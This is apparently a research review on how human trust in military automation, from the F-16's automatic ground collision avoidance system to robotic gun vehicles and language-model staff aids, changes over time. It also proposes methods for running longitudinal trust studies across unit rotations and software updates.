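| Unwanted behaviour | Many early errors | Growing concern about a new nuisance | A fix on its way |
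| "Activation rate" | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

When the first survey began, Auto-GCAS had been in service for about seven months, and the Air Force had credited it with saving one F-16 in Syria. Unit policies differed, and some units flew with the system off. Trust was higher among pilots who expected automation to be perfect, saw more benefit in the system or thought it performed well.

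Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, analysed the first year's interviews and concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. This is compatible with the survey's finding that trust was "moderate at best", because moderate trust suits a new system with many early errors. Pilots kept a healthy scepticism and attributed faults to hardware problems. Lyons also thinks technical information about the causes of errors was important in shaping how pilots reacted to them.

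In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 G, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto-GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Shapiro reports that the instructor did not know whether the student or the system had done this until they watched the cockpit recording after the flight. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reported that the Air Force later declassified the video.

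Lyons calls this save and its video the "tipping point" of the second year. Shapiro counts only four saves by then, in a fleet of more than 600 F-16s equipped with Auto-GCAS, so few pilots could have seen one firsthand. For nearly everyone else, the evidence that the system could save a life came from recordings and stories.

Pilots could also experience the recovery manoeuvre first-hand through the pilot-activated recovery system (PARS), which lets them start an automatic recovery themselves. Lemoine, who has flown the F-16, explains that PARS helps a pilot who is still conscious but knows he is disoriented. In the second year, pilots had instructions to use PARS in training, which made the manoeuvre familiar. By the third year they were also using it on operations, and Lyons reports that this increased their trust in Auto-GCAS.

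### What the activation rates count

Lyons does not define the activation rates of 10, 20 and 34 percent. They are most likely the shares of pilots who had personally experienced at least one automatic recovery. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016), which analysed the first survey, supports this reading, because about 12 percent of the 142 pilots reported having experienced an activation. The small difference from 10 percent may come from rounding or from including the interviews.

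The figures are very unlikely to be the share of flights in which the system activated. At 10 percent, a pilot who flew 100 times a year would have about ten automatic recoveries, far too many for a system designed not to interfere.

If the figures do count pilots who had ever had an activation, they should rise even when the system behaves the same way every year. If 12 percent of the pilots without an activation had their first one each year, the share with at least one would be 12 percent after one year, 23 percent after two and 32 percent after three, close to what Lyons reports. The increase is therefore not evidence that Auto-GCAS became more active or that pilots took more risks.

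The figures also include activations that were not saves. In the third year, 34 percent of the 77 surveyed pilots would be about 26 people, far more than the number of known saves at the time. Many of their activations may have felt unnecessary, yet trust was very high. In the first year, Ho and colleagues had been surprised to find that pilots did not think activations harmed the system's reputation.

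### Different pilots each year

The study cannot have been a complete panel, which would follow the same people throughout, although its name suggests a panel. The first year's survey and interviews included at most 310 pilots, assuming nobody took part in both. Lyons gives a total of about 500 F-16 pilots, so about 190 or more must have joined later.

Some pilots probably took part more than once, since the yearly samples add up to 721. But Lyons reports each year's results for the group and does not link individual pilots' answers across years. For measuring change, the study is therefore a repeated cross-section, with a largely new sample each time.

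The Auto-GCAS research can show that F-16 pilots as a group came to trust the system more, but not how many individuals changed their minds. Some sceptics may have moved to other posts and been replaced by new pilots who learned about the system in training and trusted it from the start. The survey samples also shrank by nearly half, which could have raised average trust if pilots who disliked the system were less likely to answer. Lyons's summary gives only one verdict for each year, so readers can't use it to check whether the surveys and the interviews changed by the same amount.

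### Why trust rose

The change from "moderate at best" to "very high and universal" is probably too large to be explained by changes in the samples alone. Saves, the video, better training, PARS and direct experience all increased over the same three years, and there was no comparison group of squadrons that missed one of them, so the three yearly results cannot separate their effects.

In interviews, pilots attributed much of their change of mind to the saves. Their accounts deserve some weight, but a dramatic rescue is easier to remember than a hundred uneventful flights, and those flights may have mattered more than pilots realised.

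Trust was already very high in the third year, before the fix for the new nuisance had arrived, so improved software behaviour cannot explain it. The promise of a fix may have helped, as may pilots' understanding of the problem and their ability to work around it. One save was not enough to raise trust to that level, since the first save came before the first survey, when trust was still moderate.

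In the second year, squadron pilots worried more about unwanted behaviour yet trusted the system more, which also complicates what the test pilots said about false alarms. Perhaps false alarms matter less once they are rare enough to tolerate. Lyons said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that Auto-GCAS "does not interfere very often".

The Air Force could have learned more about the causes with little extra effort. If it had shown the video to randomly chosen squadrons a month before the others, and surveyed all the squadrons during that month, the difference in trust would have measured the video's effect. Comparing pilots who had experienced an activation with those who had not would provide weaker evidence, because pilots who fly more aggressively may have both more activations and different attitudes. That comparison would also need a larger sample.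 With 26 pilots in one group and 51 in the other, the third survey would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

### Whether very high trust was justified

The designers meant Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crashes that had happened before. Pilots therefore had good reason to trust it, but not to assume it would always save them. In their study of test pilots, Lyons and colleagues warned that a pilot who assumed this might fly more aggressively and use the safety system as a combat tool. They were particularly concerned about the chevrons, which show a pilot how much room is left before the system activates.

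Ho and colleagues found in the first year that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations. By the third year, according to Lyons, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). The chevrons may have made strafing safer by giving pilots better information about the terrain, or they may have encouraged pilots to pull up later. Researchers could not tell which from a trust survey, but they could use flight recordings to compare how low pilots went before and after they started using the chevrons.

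The count of saves has the same problem. Defence Blog quotes a later Lockheed Martin tally of 10 pilots and nine F-16s saved. If some pilots took more risks because they had the system, some of those saves were from dangers they would otherwise have avoided. Crashes per flying hour are a better measure of what Auto-GCAS achieved, and so of how much trust it deserved.

### Trust thresholds in an optionally piloted aircraft

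The F-16 surveys measured trust once a year, but a pilot's willingness to leave a machine in control can change within one flight. Wang and colleagues studied these shorter-term changes in a two-seat aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot on board. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted the aircraft with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. The tests ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced about 200 hours of data.

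Two test pilots and three test engineers watched recordings of flights they had worked on and rated how much they had trusted the software at the time, from 0 (none) to 1 (absolute). They also rated their trust threshold, the amount of trust they had needed to leave the software in control. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, a person takes over when the threshold rises above their trust.

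The following invented example shows a pilot whose trust does not change during a flight.

| | Taxi | Takeoff | Cruise | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Threshold | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| What the pilot does | Leaves it on | Leaves it on | Leaves it on | Takes over |

Only the demands of the task changed, so the takeover does not show that the pilot's trust fell. A safer way to abandon a bad landing might help this pilot, because it would lower the level of trust needed to leave the software in control.

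In the Canadian tests, the threshold was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. It rose during takeoff as speed, vibration and workload increased, and the test pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. The threshold dropped once the aircraft was high enough to recover from an engine failure or a stall. It was highest during landing, which required precise control close to the ground.

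The pilots' trust in the software grew slowly during cruise, where it held its course more precisely than they did and gave a smoother ride. But better performance did not always make them trust it. For some tests, the aircraft had to rock back and forth at increasing speeds so that engineers could measure its response. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

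The test pilot sometimes took over during taxiing because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human, and taxiing was not the point of that day's test. Wang and colleagues represent this impatience as a rise in the threshold. But a pilot in a hurry may be completely confident that the software will reach the runway safely. If every reason for taking over counts as a higher threshold, the threshold can't be used to predict takeovers, because any takeover can be explained afterward by saying that the threshold rose.

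The way the five crew members rated their trust makes this worse. They inferred it afterward from when someone had disengaged the software, from body language and from how well the aircraft had followed its planned path. A takeover was therefore part of the evidence that trust had been below the threshold, and the low trust was then used to explain the takeover. The raters also knew how each flight had ended, so a landing that had felt frightening at the time could seem routine in hindsight.

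Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded trust during the flights and that the tests had another purpose. The 200 hours are also less evidence than they appear, because they are hours of aircraft data interpreted by five people who had helped test the aircraft. The study is still useful for forming hypotheses about when thresholds rise. To test them, a crew member could rate two things aloud as numbers before each phase of flight: trust, and the trust that the next phase requires. Researchers would then have both ratings before they knew whether the pilot took over.

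### Robotic gun vehicles

The US Army's Wingman programme paired a crewed Humvee with an uncrewed one that carried a gun. One crew member in the crewed vehicle drove the uncrewed one, and another aimed and fired its gun. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019), in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, describe the first week in which service members operated the system, at Fort Benning in October 2018. Four soldiers formed one crew and four marines formed the other. Each crew had an engineer to drive the crewed vehicle.

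The crews had classroom and simulator training on the first day, and each completed seven runs on the firing range over four days. A run had seven engagements, worth up to 100 points each.

| Run | Marines | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October, no ammunition | 477 | 519 |
| 23 October, live fire | 178 | 306 |
| 24 October, blanks | 543 | 655 |
| 24 October, no ammunition | 516 | 672 |
| 24 October, no ammunition | 601 | 683 |
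| 25 October, no ammunition | 579 | 677 |
| 25 October, live fire | 327 | 563 |

Both crews scored much higher in their second live-fire run than in their first, but this did not show that their weapons could be trusted, because the equipment was still failing. Technical faults occurred in 12 of the 14 runs. On the last day, the marines' gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch, and the soldiers' gun fired at too high an angle, which forced a ceasefire.

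Crew members said that losing the connection to the robot damaged their trust and that the weapon's unreliability made them feel unsafe. These comments came from written feedback and daily group discussions. Schaefer and colleagues report no trust rating for each run, although they logged every run's score and faults. Asking each service member one question about trust after each run would have added 56 ratings and shown whether trust fell after particular faults and how soon it recovered.

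The simulator may also have given the crews the wrong expectations. Its gun could turn towards a target automatically, which both crews liked, but this feature was not active on the real vehicle. A trust rating taken after the simulator session would have applied to a more capable machine than the one on the range.

A later simulator study, *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2020), did include repeated exercises. Pairs of West Point cadets operated the simulated robot under a commander played by a retired Army master gunner. Each pair practised, then completed two exercises of five engagements each. Targets stayed visible for 100 seconds in the first exercise and 50 in the second. Of the 28 cadets with usable sessions, 24 finished and were kept in the final data.

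Every pair did the easier exercise first, so a change in trust between the two could come from practice, time pressure or both. To separate these effects, half the pairs would have had to start with the harder exercise. The study aimed to find out which measures might be useful, and it compared questionnaires with gunnery scores, speech, facial expressions, heart rate and skin response. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* made a stronger claim, that crews and AI agents had "demonstrated trust and cohesion". An exploratory study of two short exercises is weak evidence for that claim, and its design could not show that the software trusted the crews.

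### Good scores and low trust at Fort Carson

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment at Fort Carson in 2020. Twelve soldiers from one platoon took part, eight as operators and gunners for robotic combat vehicles and four as crew for the armoured vehicles that carried the controls. They trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles before a live-fire exercise. Three of the four robot crews scored between 600 and 685 points out of 700, and the least experienced crew scored 299.

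Their trust was much lower than these scores might suggest.

| Average rating by robot crews | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the cameras and other awareness systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| The robotic vehicle is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| The robotic vehicle is safe (1 to 7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| The robotic vehicle is capable of autonomy (1 to 7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The scores and the ratings are compatible because the soldiers did many of the tasks by hand, even after substantial training on the automated functions. The vehicles had technical problems, and safety limits kept them slow in autonomous mode. A commander who saw only the gunnery scores might have concluded that the autonomy worked well, but the crews had succeeded largely without it.

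The operators, who drove the robots, trusted them least. They had the most direct experience of the driving software, so their ratings may have been the best informed. The gunners never used the autonomous driving but also rated it poorly, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, low ratings from an operator and a gunner in the same crew are not independent.

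The published averages for the robotic vehicle also show how combining answers can hide changes between repeated measurements. The averages are consistent with seven answers from operators and six from gunners, but only eight soldiers held those jobs, so some must have answered more than once or in both roles. Because the table combines all the answers, readers cannot tell whether trust changed from one answer to the next. The average and spread of the operators' trustworthiness ratings imply that five of the seven were the lowest possible, which left little room for trust to fall further.

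Brewer and colleagues also analysed the crews' conversations during four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6 to 8 percent of the speech in most runs but only about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score. Recording speech does not interrupt the crew, which would be a great advantage in a long study. However, four runs are too few to establish the pattern, and the difference concerns performance, so it does not yet show whether these words are related to trust.

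The 2018 and 2020 results cannot show how trust in robotic vehicles changed between those years, because the Army used different vehicles and different soldiers, and only the 2020 study reports trust scores. Together, the two studies show that field crews can distrust a machine for good reasons, and that the crews' performance may improve while those reasons remain.

### Language-model aids for military staff

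No published study appears to have measured the trust of the same military staff repeatedly while they used a language-model aid. Armed forces are already using such aids in exercises, so researchers have opportunities to do this.

The closest controlled study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), tested a different kind of aid. West Point cadets and members of the public used the shape of aircraft's wings and tails to decide whether they were friendly or hostile. Each person classified ten aircraft. After each first answer, everyone outside the control group received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The study therefore measured reliance up to ten times per person, but participants answered questions about trust in AI only once, at the end. The results can show how often people followed advice, but not whether their trust rose or fell as they received it.

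Accounts from exercises describe longer use but do not include measurements of trust. An article in War on the Rocks discusses students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College who used a language model in several planning exercises. In an account from the Modern War Institute, a unit that used AI during a training rotation found it most valuable for five planning tasks that involved much clerical work and little judgement, including processing a new order from division headquarters. This is useful evidence about which tasks staff will rely on an aid for, but it provides little information about officers in the same headquarters who found the aid unhelpful and stopped using it.

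In a multi-day exercise described in Small Wars Journal, staff fed the model's own summaries back to it, and by the third day it was predicting the enemy's order of march and likely objectives five days ahead. A trust rating at the end of such an exercise would be hard to interpret. Staff who trusted the model more on day three than on day one would have been judging different work on each day. They also could not yet know whether a five-day forecast was right, and any error in an early summary could have carried over into later ones.

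There is also evidence that staff should trust language models only with certain tasks. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, experiments at the US Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command showed that language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering material over long periods. Newer models may do better, so researchers would need to test the version that a headquarters uses.

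The F-16 study is an imperfect guide to how trust in these aids will develop. Auto-GCAS does one job, and a video can show it pulling an aircraft out of a dive. A staff aid does dozens of jobs, and its accuracy is harder to judge because a plan can succeed despite a mistake in the aid's summary or fail even though the summary was correct. Staff may therefore come to trust the aid because they see every day that its writing is fluent and it saves them time, long before they have good evidence that its work is accurate.

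## How to run a trust study through exercises and unit rotations

A researcher who follows a headquarters staff through a training cycle faces problems that laboratory studies avoid, any of which can look like a change in trust. People leave for other posts, exercises are months apart and set different tasks, and only a few headquarters may be available. The supplier may also replace the software halfway through.

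### When people leave and arrive

Suppose ten officers use a planning aid. Five rate their trust in it at 3 out of 7 and five at 5, so the mean is 4.0. Three of the officers who gave a 3 then leave. The other seven give the same ratings as before, but the group's mean rises to 4.4. If three replacements arrive and all rate the aid 5, the mean rises again, to 4.6.

| | People | First wave | Second wave |
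|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Left | 3 | 3.0 | – |
| Arrived | 3 | – | 5.0 |
| Everyone present | 10 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The departures raised the mean by 0.4 and the arrivals raised it by another 0.2, but none of the seven people who stayed changed their rating. The mean of 4.6 correctly describes the present staff, but it does not show that using the aid builds trust. Turnover can also hide a real change. If three of the seven had each raised their rating by a point and the replacements had all rated the aid 2, the mean would have been 4.0 both times.

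Researchers should run separate analyses for the people who stay, those who leave and those who arrive. They should measure time for new arrivals from each person's first use of the aid, because an officer who joins in month six is a beginner among experienced users.

Participants who leave the unit should give an exit rating in their last week. Suppose a sceptic rates the aid 3 in March, loses faith in it after an error in April and leaves in May. Without an exit rating, his last recorded score is the 3 he gave before the error. Collecting exit ratings mainly adds administrative work, since someone in the personnel office has to tell the researcher about each departure in time.

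To separate the three groups, the researcher must know which surveys came from the same person, but people may answer less honestly if they must give their names. A common solution is a code that participants rebuild at each wave from facts about themselves. Russell and Russell (2019) used such codes in *The evolution of mental health outcomes across a combat deployment cycle*, which followed 585 soldiers in a National Guard brigade from Guam before, during and after they deployed to Afghanistan. They received 526 surveys before the deployment, 571 during it and 472 afterwards, but could match only 248 people across all three.

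Most of that loss probably came from failed matching rather than attrition. The three waves were missing 59, 14 and 113 replies, so if the brigade's membership stayed the same, at least 399 people answered all three, and the codes failed to link at least 151 of them. Russell and Russell used cautious matching rules and switched to multilevel models, which can include people without a full set of three linked replies.

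When a trust study fails to link one person's records, it looks as if one person left and another arrived. Comparing the apparent departures with the personnel office's count would reveal these failures. Some mismatches can be repaired. *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings* describes a code made from the first road a person lived on, their day of birth and their mother's maiden name. The researchers treated two codes as the same person's if they were at least 80 percent alike and age and gender also matched. In a seven-character code, that allows for one typing error.

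Match rates can reach 92.7 percent, according to *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide-prevention study in the US Air Force. *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program* notes that codes work better in small units, but small units offer less anonymity. The Guam code included the day and year of birth, so in a staff of 20, a clerk with a list of birthdays could identify almost everyone. An outside researcher should therefore hold the forms. The same code has to appear in the aid's usage logs so that researchers can compare each officer's reported trust with her use of the aid.

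### Gaps between exercises

Suppose a staff's average trust is 5.0 at the end of one exercise, 4.4 on the first morning of the next and 5.2 at its end. A researcher who asks only on the last day of each exercise would report a gain of 0.2 and miss the drop of 0.6 between exercises and the rise of 0.8 during the second. Asking for a rating on the first morning back, before anyone opens the aid, captures both changes and takes each person a minute or two.

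The two ratings don't show why trust fell. Officers may have forgotten how to use the aid, heard a bad story about it or tried a better aid. Asking them each month to rate their trust and report what they have used or heard would narrow down the causes. A stronger test is to have a random half of the staff spend 30 minutes with the aid midway through the gap. If their trust falls less than that of the other half, lack of use probably caused part of the loss. The drawbacks are that they lose half an hour of work and may tell the others what they saw.

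Researchers should also plan around predictable absences. *The IMPROVE-GAP Trial aiming to improve evidence-based management of community-acquired pneumonia* planned a two-week pause in recruitment over Christmas because of bed closures and staff leave. In Guam, about 50 soldiers had deployed ahead of the main unit and missed the first survey. They could join later waves but had no baseline. Researchers should therefore conduct the baseline survey before the advance party leaves, even if this means visiting the unit twice.

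### Tasks that change

If a staff plans a defence in March and a river crossing in June, a fall in trust may mean only that the aid is worse at river crossings. The first exercise can also affect trust ratings in the second. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that people who see an AI system perform well may carry high expectations over to a very different task.

An anchor task, repeated at every wave, helps to separate a change in trust from a change in work. For example, officers could spend 30 minutes on the first morning checking a summary of an order that contains a known number of errors. They need a new order each time because they would remember the old one. The researcher has to write several versions of similar difficulty and give them to different staffs in different sequences. Preparing them may take an experienced planner weeks.

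Researchers should also ask how much participants trust the aid with each main task. An officer may trust it to reformat an order but not to calculate fuel, and her overall rating will then depend on which task she last used it for.

### Introducing the aid at different dates

Even when the same people do the same task, trust may rise because of something that happened outside the study. In a staggered introduction, often called a stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually receives the aid, but the researcher randomly chooses which units start first. The units still waiting show how trust changes over the same period without the aid.

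In this invented example, three units start using the aid in months 0, 2 and 4. Before starting, they rate how much they expect to trust it. In month 3, the division commander praises the aid in front of all three units.

| | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, starts in month 0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Second unit, starts in month 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Third unit, starts in month 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

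The first unit gained 1.1 over four months of using the aid, but the third unit gained 0.5 without using it, so use probably accounts for 0.6 of the first unit's gain. A researcher who studied only the first unit would credit use with the full 1.1.

Comparing units that have used the system with units that have not treats expectations and ratings based on experience as the same kind of answer, which is doubtful because people may give the same number for different reasons. Comparing units that have all started using the system, but on different dates, avoids this problem. In month 4, the first unit's trust rating is 0.2 points higher than the second's, after two extra months of use.

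Medical researchers have planned such trials for decision aids. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes a trial of an electronic warning for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, in five hospitals run by Saudi Arabia's Ministry of National Guard Health Affairs. After two months without the warning, 45 wards receive it in nine random groups of five. Each group's start date stays secret until a month beforehand, so staff have little time to change their behaviour in anticipation.

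Armed forces will rarely have 45 comparable units. *Partnering with health system operations leadership to develop a controlled implementation trial* describes a smaller design, in which nine sites treating veterans started in three groups, four months apart. *Implementing a personalized pharmaceutical plan in kidney or liver transplant patients* describes a plan to switch 12 hospital units one at a time.

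Units waiting for the aid may hear about it from units that already have it. To limit this, *A participatory and comprehensive intervention to improve violence prevention* took location into account when randomising work units. One of the study's two sectors missed the first start date because of late recruitment. A military researcher should expect similar delays and keep a spare start date.

Commanders may object more to waiting for AI than to the questionnaires. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) ordered a funding review of exercises that do not meaningfully include AI, so a staff that exercises without any AI might put its exercise budget at risk.

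It would also be hard to find one. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial language models, had attracted 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel by September 2026, as Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Staffs waiting for the new aid can keep the tools they already have, as long as the researcher records which ones they use. The study then measures what the new aid adds to those tools.

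### Three or four crews

Averages mean little when a study has only three or four crews. A multiple-baseline design instead analyzes each crew separately. The researcher collects many trust ratings from every crew, introduces the same change to each at a different time, and checks whether a crew's ratings shift when the change reaches it.

Suppose three drone crews already use the vehicle-marking aid and rate their trust in it weekly. The researcher adds a display of the aid's confidence for the first crew in week 4, the second in week 8 and the third in week 12. The display is the likely cause if each crew's trust rises by a point the week it gets the display and otherwise stays level, but not if trust rises in all three crews in week 4.

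With random timing, the researcher can calculate how likely the pattern is to occur by chance. Three crews can take their turns in six orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six, or one time in 24 with four crews. The researcher can also draw each crew's start week at random from its own four-week window, which gives 64 possible schedules for three crews.

Practical pressures often make it hard to randomise the timing. *The Impact of the Carer Support Needs Assessment Tool (CSNAT)* reports a trial at three bases of a palliative-care service, which preferred to start with the base that had run the pilot and was readiest. That was sensible for the service, but such a base may respond differently from the others, and the calculation of chance no longer applies without a random order. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* shows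 that randomising is possible with only three hospitals. The trial compared 75 hospital-weeks of usual care with 75 after the change.

They also left four weeks at each hospital to set up the new practice before measuring its effect. A trust researcher should keep measuring through those weeks, because trust usually changes fastest when a system is new.

This design suits sudden changes to an aid that crews already use, such as a new display or a training session. It detects slow growth in trust poorly, because such growth has no clear starting week. It also requires dozens of ratings from each crew, and its results may not apply to other crews.

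### When the software changes

The aid may change more during a study than its users do. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A study of the platform's first nine months would therefore have started with models from one company and ended with models from three.

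By September 2026, the Pentagon had largely replaced the old model, Claude, on its classified networks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude in operations through the Maven Smart System, a military platform made by Palantir. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models, and had switched Maven months earlier (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

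Michael added that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending his own department's decision and gave no figures. Operators' ratings of Maven from before and after the switch would have been much better evidence.

More changes are likely because the Department of War wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

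Use has spread just as quickly. An official quoted by Harper said that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI before the current administration, and that about 500,000 now used it nearly every day. The totals are uncertain. Harper's article gave 1.7 million users overall, but a day later *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure for a single week, so the two counts must differ in date or definition.

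Some changes to a system are hard to see. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day for a month. On day 15, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface, where the most visible change was a renamed option. For five of the eight quantities they tracked, every later value fell outside the range of all the earlier ones. A monthly trust survey might have recorded the effect of such a change on users without showing what caused it.

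*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users. A new safety filter can count even if the underlying model stays the same. A study's version log should therefore include the date of each update, the model's name, and any changes to filters, instructions, the interface and the documents the aid can search. The researcher can look for unannounced changes by giving the aid the same 50 test questions every week, though someone has to mark the answers.

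Users cannot be relied on to notice when a system's model changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had people identify historical photographs over eight trials. Each trial used a facial-recognition model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. They had difficulty noticing the changes, even though these affected their behaviour and performance.

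Announcing an update can affect trust too. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites research in which simply telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. The event record should therefore include what users heard about each update, and when.

Some evidence suggests that a new version restarts the novelty effect. Chat logs in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) show that users had settled into ways of phrasing requests with GPT-3.5. When they switched to GPT-4, their phrasing changed about as much as a new user's does. They chose to switch, so they may have been keener to explore than officers whose model is changed for them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that opinions kept changing after a release,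 so a single rating after an update is not enough.

At each wave, researchers should ask separately about trust in the product and trust in the current version:

- "How much do you trust the planning aid in general?"
- "How much do you trust the version you have used since 3 June?"

Suppose an officer rates her trust in the product and in its current version. Before an update, she answers 5 to both questions. Afterwards, she answers 5 for the product and 3 for the version, so she has lost trust in the new version but expects the supplier to fix it. If she answers 3 to both a month later, the bad version has damaged her trust in the product. A single question could not distinguish these stages. If she does not know that the version changed, however, the question about the version adds little, and the researcher has to rely on the log.

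A more accurate version can also cause harm. Suppose the old version got 90 of 100 tasks right, including every fuel calculation, and the new one gets 95 right but makes mistakes in three fuel calculations. An officer who had learned not to check the fuel figures will now miss those errors. For this reason, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argued that updates should stay compatible with what users have learned to expect. The weekly test should therefore report results for each type of task as well as a total.

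It is usually better to let an update happen, and switch a random half of the users two weeks early, than to ask the supplier to freeze the aid for the whole study. The difference in trust between the two halves then shows the new version's effect. The drawback is that colleagues at neighbouring desks may get different answers to the same question during those two weeks. Freezing the aid would give the cleanest trajectories, but staff would have to work with an ageing model, which would breach the 30-day policy, and the results would describe a version that others had stopped using.

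### Six headquarters over nine months

Suppose six brigade headquarters are due to receive a language-model aid that summarises orders and drafts plans. Twenty officers and sergeants in each headquarters agree to take part, making 120 people. All six headquarters hold week-long exercises in months 2, 5 and 8.

The researcher draws lots to divide the staffs into three pairs. One pair receives the aid in month 1, another in month 4 and the third in month 7. Each pair plans with its existing tools until it receives the aid.

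| Time with the aid | Month 2 exercise | Month 5 exercise | Month 8 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| Second pair | Waiting | 1 month | 4 months |
| Third pair | Waiting | Waiting | 1 month |

Everyone completes a full questionnaire in month 0, before any briefing on the aid, and again in months 5 and 9. They also give short ratings every month, as well as on the first morning and last evening of each exercise. People who leave give an exit rating, and new arrivals give a rating before they first use the aid.

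On the short form, participants report their trust in the product, their trust in the current version, and their workload. They also estimate how many of the aid's next 100 factual statements will be correct, and the researcher compares this estimate with a checked sample of the aid's work. Staffs still waiting for the aid report only their workload and how much they expect to trust it. Logs show which drafts officers used and whether they opened the source documents. At the start of each exercise, staffs with the aid do a 30-minute anchor task in which they check a summary of 20 statements, four of them false. All this takes about two hours per person over nine months, mostly for the anchor tasks.

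**Event records.** One person in each headquarters notes each serious error, when it occurred and when the staff learned of it. They also record postings, briefings, orders about using the aid, and stories going round. The researcher keeps the version log and runs the weekly test questions.

Within one staff, experience with the aid and calendar time increase together, so their effects can only be separated by comparing staffs. In month 8, the three pairs have used the aid for seven, four and one months, but the date and the version are the same for all. Comparing the pairs when each has had the aid for one month instead holds experience constant while the date, and perhaps the version, changes.

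Four staffs, with 80 members in total, will be using the aid in month 6. If the supplier replaces the model that month, 40 members chosen at random switch to the new version two weeks before the rest. Comparing the two groups during those weeks gives a good chance of detecting a difference in trust of about 0.6 standard deviations between the versions.

The main analysis is a growth model with terms for staff, months of use, calendar month and version. The researcher reports results separately for people who stayed, people who left and people who arrived. Because there are only six staffs, she repeats the analysis for each of the 90 allocations that drawing lots could have produced. If the real allocation shows a larger gain from use than the other 89, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 percent.

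This design could detect only large effects of longer use. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point and those within a staff correlate at 0.1, comparing the first and third pairs in month 8 would have a good chance of detecting only a difference of about 1.1 points or more. That figure is optimistic because each side has only two staffs. Using every wave would help, though less than adding staffs.

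The study could not show how trust develops after eight months, and its evidence on more than five months of use would come from only two headquarters. It also could not show how officers would treat the aid in combat, when a bad plan could kill people and an enemy might feed the aid false reports. Staffs still waiting for the aid would probably hear about it from friends in other headquarters, which would make its effect look smaller.

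Even a study of this size would include few rare failures. The 120 people would use the aid for about 600 person-months. If each handled ten of its drafts a week, and one draft in 5,000 contained a disastrous error, the study would record about five such errors. The researcher could describe how trust changed after each one, but five cases in different staffs, perhaps with different versions of the aid, would be too few to predict how trust would change after a sixth.
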